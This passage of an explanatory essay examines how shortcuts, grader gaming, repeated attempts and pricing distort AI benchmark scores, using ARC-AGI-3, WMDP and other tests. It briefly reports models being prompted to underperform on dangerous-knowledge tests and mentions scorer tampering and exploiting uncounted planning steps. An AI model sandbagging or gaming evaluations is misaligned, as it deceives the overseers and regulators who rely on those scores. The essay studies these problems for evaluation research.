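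Preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it the rules of a game, so the adapted score doesn't come from a shortcut in the sense used here. The standard score measures both how well a model learns the game and how well it manages with limited notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

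The single score also hides different kinds of failure. An agent would get 70% if it completed every level with about 20% more actions than the baseline. It could get a similar score by matching people on most levels and failing the later ones.

Higher scores did not always cost more to achieve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort.

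| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapted: score | Adapted: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard set-up, the best score also took the least computing. When the model thought more before each move, it wasted fewer moves, and finishing games in fewer actions saved more computing than the extra thinking used. In o3's case, the extra effort went into more attempts at the same puzzle.

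### Does cost separate skill from shortcuts?

François Chollet, who created ARC to test intelligence, argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. On that view, a system that needs thousands of attempts to find a rule is less intelligent than one that needs three, even if both produce the right grid.

If a brute-force search program has 100 basic operations, each additional step in the rule multiplies the number of chains of operations to try by 100. A solver that works out the steps from the examples doesn't face the same growth. So if the cost of running a system rises very steeply as rules get longer, the system is probably using brute-force search. A single price isn't enough to tell, because the test depends on how fast the cost rises.

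The price of a test run also doesn't reflect what the system learned beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on enough similar puzzles that they need to adapt less during the test. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles may solve the next one for little money, but Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently the model acquired the skill.

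Many shortcuts use few resources. Estimating traffic from two minutes of video takes less work than counting every car, and NoSense needs to keep only four frames. Case and Danger's search program costs $0.000035 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a cost of $0.20 per puzzle for the competition winner, which used a neural network and scored 24%. Per puzzle solved, the search is about 3,000 times cheaper, although the two systems faced different sets of puzzles. If low cost were a sign of skill, the search program would rank far above the network.

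Counting actions avoids the problem of prices, but the rules do not count the agent's reasoning steps or tool calls. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a system that takes advantage of this. A language model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. It could try a million plans this way, and only the moves it makes in the real game would count.

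The score is still informative, because the agent must learn the rules from few real actions before it can plan in an imitation of the game, and this is part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. A low action count is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't search blindly in the game itself, though it doesn't show whether the agent did so while planning.

Zeng and colleagues' 99% also depends partly on extra attempts. They ran every public game with one model, used a stronger model to rerun the games where the first scored below 80, and kept the better result. They used the game's own score to choose between the attempts, just as researchers use an answer key when they calculate coverage.

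High cost doesn't by itself show that a system used a shortcut, because prices also change for reasons unrelated to how the system solves problems. ARC Prize has twice revised the dollar figures for o3's 2024 runs to match newer price lists, although the runs stayed the same. Newer models then reached similar scores for far less money. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score of 88.0% on the first ARC benchmark at $0.67 per puzzle, while o3's 87.5% cost about 6,800 times as much. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

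Comparing a model's cost with a person's requires an equally arbitrary choice of what to count as the human cost. ARC Prize paid participants about $130 per session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That comes to about $19 for a solved game. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $475 for each of the 55 games, or 25 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that powering a player's brain would take $0.00067 of electricity per game. On that basis the model costs 700,000 times as much, but neither ratio is evidence of whether it reasoned.

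People also search when they play ARC-AGI-3. They press buttons to find out what happens, run into dead ends and sometimes restart a level. Luck affects how long this takes. ARC Prize switched its baseline from the second-best player to the median after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the lowest possible number of actions. Trying things out is part of how a skilled player learns an unfamiliar game, so a search counts as a shortcut only when it replaces that learning.

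### Reading a plot of score against cost

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against what it cost to run. Buyers can use the plot to find the system that reaches a given score for the least money at the listed prices. If it connects runs of the same model at different budgets, it also shows how much the score rises with extra computing. o3 used 172 times the computing to gain 11.8 points, which a reader who saw only its 87.5% score would not know.

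Comparisons between systems are harder to interpret. One system may cost less to run than another because it reasons better, because it trained on similar puzzles, because its provider cut prices or because it found a shortcut. Recording tokens, actions and computing time alongside dollars would remove the effect of price changes, but the other explanations would remain.

Even a complete curve for one system can't show which method it uses. The solver that slips on 98% of attempts and the one that guesses among fifty answers would have the same curve of coverage against attempts, and the same curve of coverage against cost if their attempts cost the same. A test designer could distinguish them by changing the item so that the right answer is no longer among the fifty. The guesser's coverage would then fall to zero no matter how many attempts it made, while the other solver's would stay at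 87%.

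## Surveys of benchmarks and what a score can support

The evidence so far comes from benchmarks that people chose to examine, often because they suspected a problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) instead reviews the papers behind 445 language model benchmarks to assess how well designers justify their claims about what their tests measure.

The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers then read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

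| What the reviewers recorded | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Uses human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, which is about 37% of all the articles. Another 22% of the articles gave no definition, leaving about 41% with a widely accepted one. Benchmarks of "harmlessness", for example, rely on a contested definition. "Reasoning" is no easier to define. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers moved around a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They had almost no consensus on what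 reasoning means in an AI system.

Reusing old questions can introduce shortcuts. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which contestants take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. The solver who tried whole numbers in x² − 7x + 12 = 0 also benefited from easy numbers.

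The lack of statistics is a separate problem. If two models each answer 200 questions and score 70% and 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. More questions would reduce that error but would not remove a shortcut. The sampling solver in the toy benchmark would still score about 95% on a thousand questions of the same kind.

The review has limits. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out everything published since 2024 and tests that companies release without formal peer review.

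### The European Commission's review

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews criticism of benchmarks in about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. The team started with one well-known critique, then followed its references and the later papers that cited it. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure, gaming and weak construct validity.

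One example is a program that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the program had learned to detect the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Doctors have already diagnosed patients who have a drain, so the program worked best on patients who didn't need its diagnosis.

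Eriksson and colleagues selected publications that criticise benchmarks, so their review can identify kinds of problem but not how common they are. Bean and colleagues' figures show how often designers leave out a definition or a justification. Neither review can show how much shortcuts inflate any particular score.

How well a benchmark is justified doesn't always show whether its scores are inflated. Yang and colleagues explained what their video recall task was meant to measure and looked for shortcuts in other benchmarks, yet NoSense scored 98% on the task. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, although its designers had published no analysis of models' errors. Measuring inflation requires running a system on the test, as Chandak and colleagues did with the questions hidden.

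### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Psychologists can't observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they often check a test's construct validity, or how well it measures that ability, by comparing its scores with those from other tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in much the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. The scores therefore give little reason to think that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things.

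Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats into just two categories, those marked by a language model and those not, a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

BBQ, a test of social bias, may measure reasoning ability rather than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a model that reasons better could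 appear less biased even if its bias hasn't changed.

However, a general ability that raises all scores would make rankings agree even if each benchmark measured its own skill perfectly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect. Their method is better for finding benchmarks that deserve a closer look than for proving what a benchmark measures.

### From a score to a skill

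*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, so it can support one conclusion and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

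The usual argument from a capability test has four steps:

1. The system got most of the items right.
2. Getting most of them right requires the target skill.
3. So the system has the skill.
4. So it will do well on other tasks that need the skill.

Grader gaming breaks step 1, because the scorer records successes that never happened. Most other shortcuts break step 2, because a system can get the items right by copying published answers, reading cues in the options, sampling the input or searching for an answer that fits. A substitute solver tests step 2 directly, since it gets items right without the skill.

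When a system gets many attempts at each item, the argument can fail at step 2 if lucky guesses are enough to pass. It can also fail at step 4 if the system has the skill but rarely gets an item right, and the user has no answer key to pick out the right attempt.

Step 2 is often partly true, and Bayes' rule shows how much a shortcut weakens it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the skill, and that a model with the skill would pass the test 90% of the time. If a model without the skill would pass only 5% of the time, then after a pass

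P(skill | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

If a shortcut lets models without the skill pass 60% of the time, the probability after a pass is only 60%.

An evaluator can fix step 2 by describing the skill more narrowly. For Cambrian-S, the skill would become counting objects only in places the camera never revisits. But a narrower skill supports fewer predictions at step 4, and this one would exclude places the camera revisits, which is where most people want to count objects.

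### Predicting other scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka separate several predictions that step 4 treats as one. The most modest is that a system will do equally well on new items of the same kind. Their sufficient conditions for this are that the system is independent of the test items, the items are a random sample, and there are enough of them.

A shortcut can leave this prediction intact, as it did for the network that sorted stars and moons by position.

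Predictions about other benchmarks need further evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a test of classifying photographs. When researchers followed the original procedure to rebuild it with new photographs, programs scored about 11% to 14% worse but kept the same ranking. The ranking also held on quite different image collections. ImageNet scores are therefore better evidence of which of two programs is more accurate than of how often either will be wrong elsewhere.

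The scoring rule also affects what an ImageNet score means. A program could name five things and get full credit if one matched the label. For a photo of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as a perfect answer.

Researchers can check predictions about other benchmarks without settling what the underlying skill is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) estimates a set of capabilities from many benchmark results, then uses them to predict scores on different kinds of benchmark. It predicted these scores more accurately than methods that rely on a model's size. Accurate predictions are evidence about performance on other tests, but those tests may have shortcuts too.

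### If it works, does the method matter?

It is reasonable to accept a right answer, however the system found it, when the system will work under the same conditions as in the test. For example, if a city wants a rough count of cars on a road with steady traffic, a program that samples two minutes in every hour is good enough.

The objection fails when the conditions the shortcut depends on no longer hold. Sampling fails if the traffic comes in bursts, and the program that looked for chest drains fails on patients who haven't been treated yet. Users can check whether those conditions hold if they know what the shortcut is, but they can't learn that from the score alone.

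### Is the intended method just the human one?

Another objection is that calling something a shortcut merely penalises machines for not thinking like people. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the mistake of treating any difference from the human method as a sign that a system lacks real competence. They say that human abilities are a good place to start when looking for abilities in a model, but that the model's version need not match the human one in detail.

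The definition of a shortcut allows for this, since M(q) can include methods that no person has used. But experts can only assess a method they can see, so when a system's internal procedure is unknown, they have to judge it by how well the system performs on new and varied items.

### Can a system use a shortcut and still have the skill?

Finding a shortcut in a test weakens a pass as evidence of the skill, but it isn't evidence that the skill is absent. In the Bayes example, the shortcut reduced the probability of skill after a pass from 95% to 60%, which is still above the evaluator's starting estimate of 50%.

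One system can contain both memorised answers and a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division. A network could develop a general procedure while its memorised answers still interfered with it, and the network did better on new sums once training had removed those answers.

A model's skill may also be clear from other work. For example, a model might find a proof of an open problem in mathematics, and a computer might check every step. A correct final answer reached by luck would not pass that check, so the flaws of answer-only tests would be no reason to doubt the mathematical ability behind the proof.

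Even a model that produces such a proof may have an inflated benchmark score, because it may get some test items right by guessing. If a mathematician guided the work, the proof is evidence of what the model and the mathematician could do together. It would also be little evidence about other models with similar scores.

### Are unused shortcuts harmless?

A shortcut can matter even if current models don't use it. Training for a higher score tends to teach models the shortcut, and researchers may then draw the wrong conclusion about which training methods improve the skill. shash42 accepts that an unused shortcut doesn't matter to someone who cares only about scores at launch.

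shash42 therefore suggests that designers imagine a model trained on many similar items until it scores 90%, then ask what it still could not do. They can also train a small model, or ask a coding agent to look for exploits. Designers often try to make scores as low as possible at launch, but shash42 would rather they kept scores low after someone has tried hard to raise them.

Brown and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, because training LLaVA-Video-7B on questions from the same templates raised its score nearly as much without the video as with it. The argument is weaker for a private test that evaluators use once, because developers have had no chance to train for it. Even then, a model may have learned the same shortcut from similar public tests.

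### What a wrong score does to a safety decision

Governments and companies use capability tests to decide how to treat a model. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in classifying models by systemic risk, and that this classification determines what developers must do. They warn that the classification may give a false sense of security if the benchmarks don't capture the risk.

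The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a test in which three models saw only the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. All three chose the right option on the same 405 questions, or 32%. If the models had guessed independently among four options, they would all have been right on about 20. Some of the 405 may still reflect knowledge of biology, because a model can sometimes recognise the only true statement among the options.

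A model that got those 405 questions right from cues alone and guessed the rest would score about 49%, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing. A regulator who restricted every model that scored above 45% would restrict this model even if it had no dangerous knowledge.

Real scores are higher than that. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 78.1% for the developer's own model on the biology questions and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, another openly available model. The comparison is meant to show whether the new model adds to the existing risk. This is a sensible use of the test because both models can use the shortcut. But shortcuts can hide differences between models. If both models got all 405 shortcut questions right, their scores on the other 868 would be about 68% and 80%, a gap of 12 points instead of 8.

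Even without shortcuts, a high score would not establish that a model could help someone build a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about WMDP's chemistry questions. For biological weapons, the report also considers tests of AI agents, refusals and how much the model helps people.

An inflated score can also lead to too much trust. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. A hospital that relied on this result might let the model read scans, even though the test gave no evidence that it could.

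Some shortcuts are themselves dangerous capabilities. An agent that finds published attack code and runs it may succeed against a real target, even if the test was meant to measure whether it could devise the attack itself. Evaluators should count that success when they assess the danger, but not when they assess the agent's originality. Copying a flag from a competition walkthrough, by contrast, would not help an agent break into a company's network.

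The right decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between interpreting a score and acting on it, and argue that the consequences should affect how much evidence people demand. A doubtful score can therefore be enough to justify restricting a model but not enough to justify trusting it. Suppose that restricting a model does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted does 10. Restriction then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, so the 60% from the weak test in the Bayes example would be enough. For a hospital that needed to be 99% sure before it removed human review, even the 95% from the better test would be too low.

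Low scores need checking as well. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on harmless ones.

### What each remedy rules out

No single remedy removes every shortcut. The table compares the main ones.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
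| Fresh, private items | Copying published answers | Cues, sampling and search |
| Written answers instead of options | Cues in the options | Common answers and search |
| Test-set Stress-Test, with filtering | Many patterns that a trained text-only model can learn | Shortcuts that use the image or video |
| Altered tests | The suspected shortcut | Shortcuts nobody suspected |
| Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Guesses that readers can see in the solution | Guesses behind a convincing derivation |
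| Efficiency scoring | Long blind searches through scored actions | Cheap shortcuts and search during planning |
| Restricted access and log reviews | Many cases of looking up answers or tampering with the scorer | Solutions remembered from training |

The US standards agency NIST has chosen the first of these remedies for a new programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text.

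Altering a test to remove a shortcut can also introduce a new difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires the solver to count positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without running code. The lower score could therefore come from poor analogical reasoning or from poor counting.

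Reading solutions remains useful even when nearly every model gets the answers right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether correct solutions alone contain information about a model's wider capabilities. Judges who compared solutions in pairs predicted the capabilities of 16 models better than a baseline did. Predictions from simple features such as length did not clearly beat the baseline. The solutions therefore contained information missing from the score, though the experiment did not measure how many solutions were shortcuts.

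Better documentation gives other people a specific claim to test, though it doesn't remove a shortcut. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what a test measures and what it leaves out before they run it. It also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement. NAAIMES warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy to score automatically over the ones they care about.

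Evaluators can rely less on inferring skill from a score if they measure the outcome they want. In a randomised trial, for example, researchers could give an AI system to a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors and compare how accurately the two halves diagnose patients. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a trial can show whether access to the system caused a difference. The trial alone doesn't show how the system produced the difference, or whether the result would hold for other people, tasks or versions of the system. If most of the trial's patients with collapsed lungs already had chest drains, the program that looked for drains could still appear to work.
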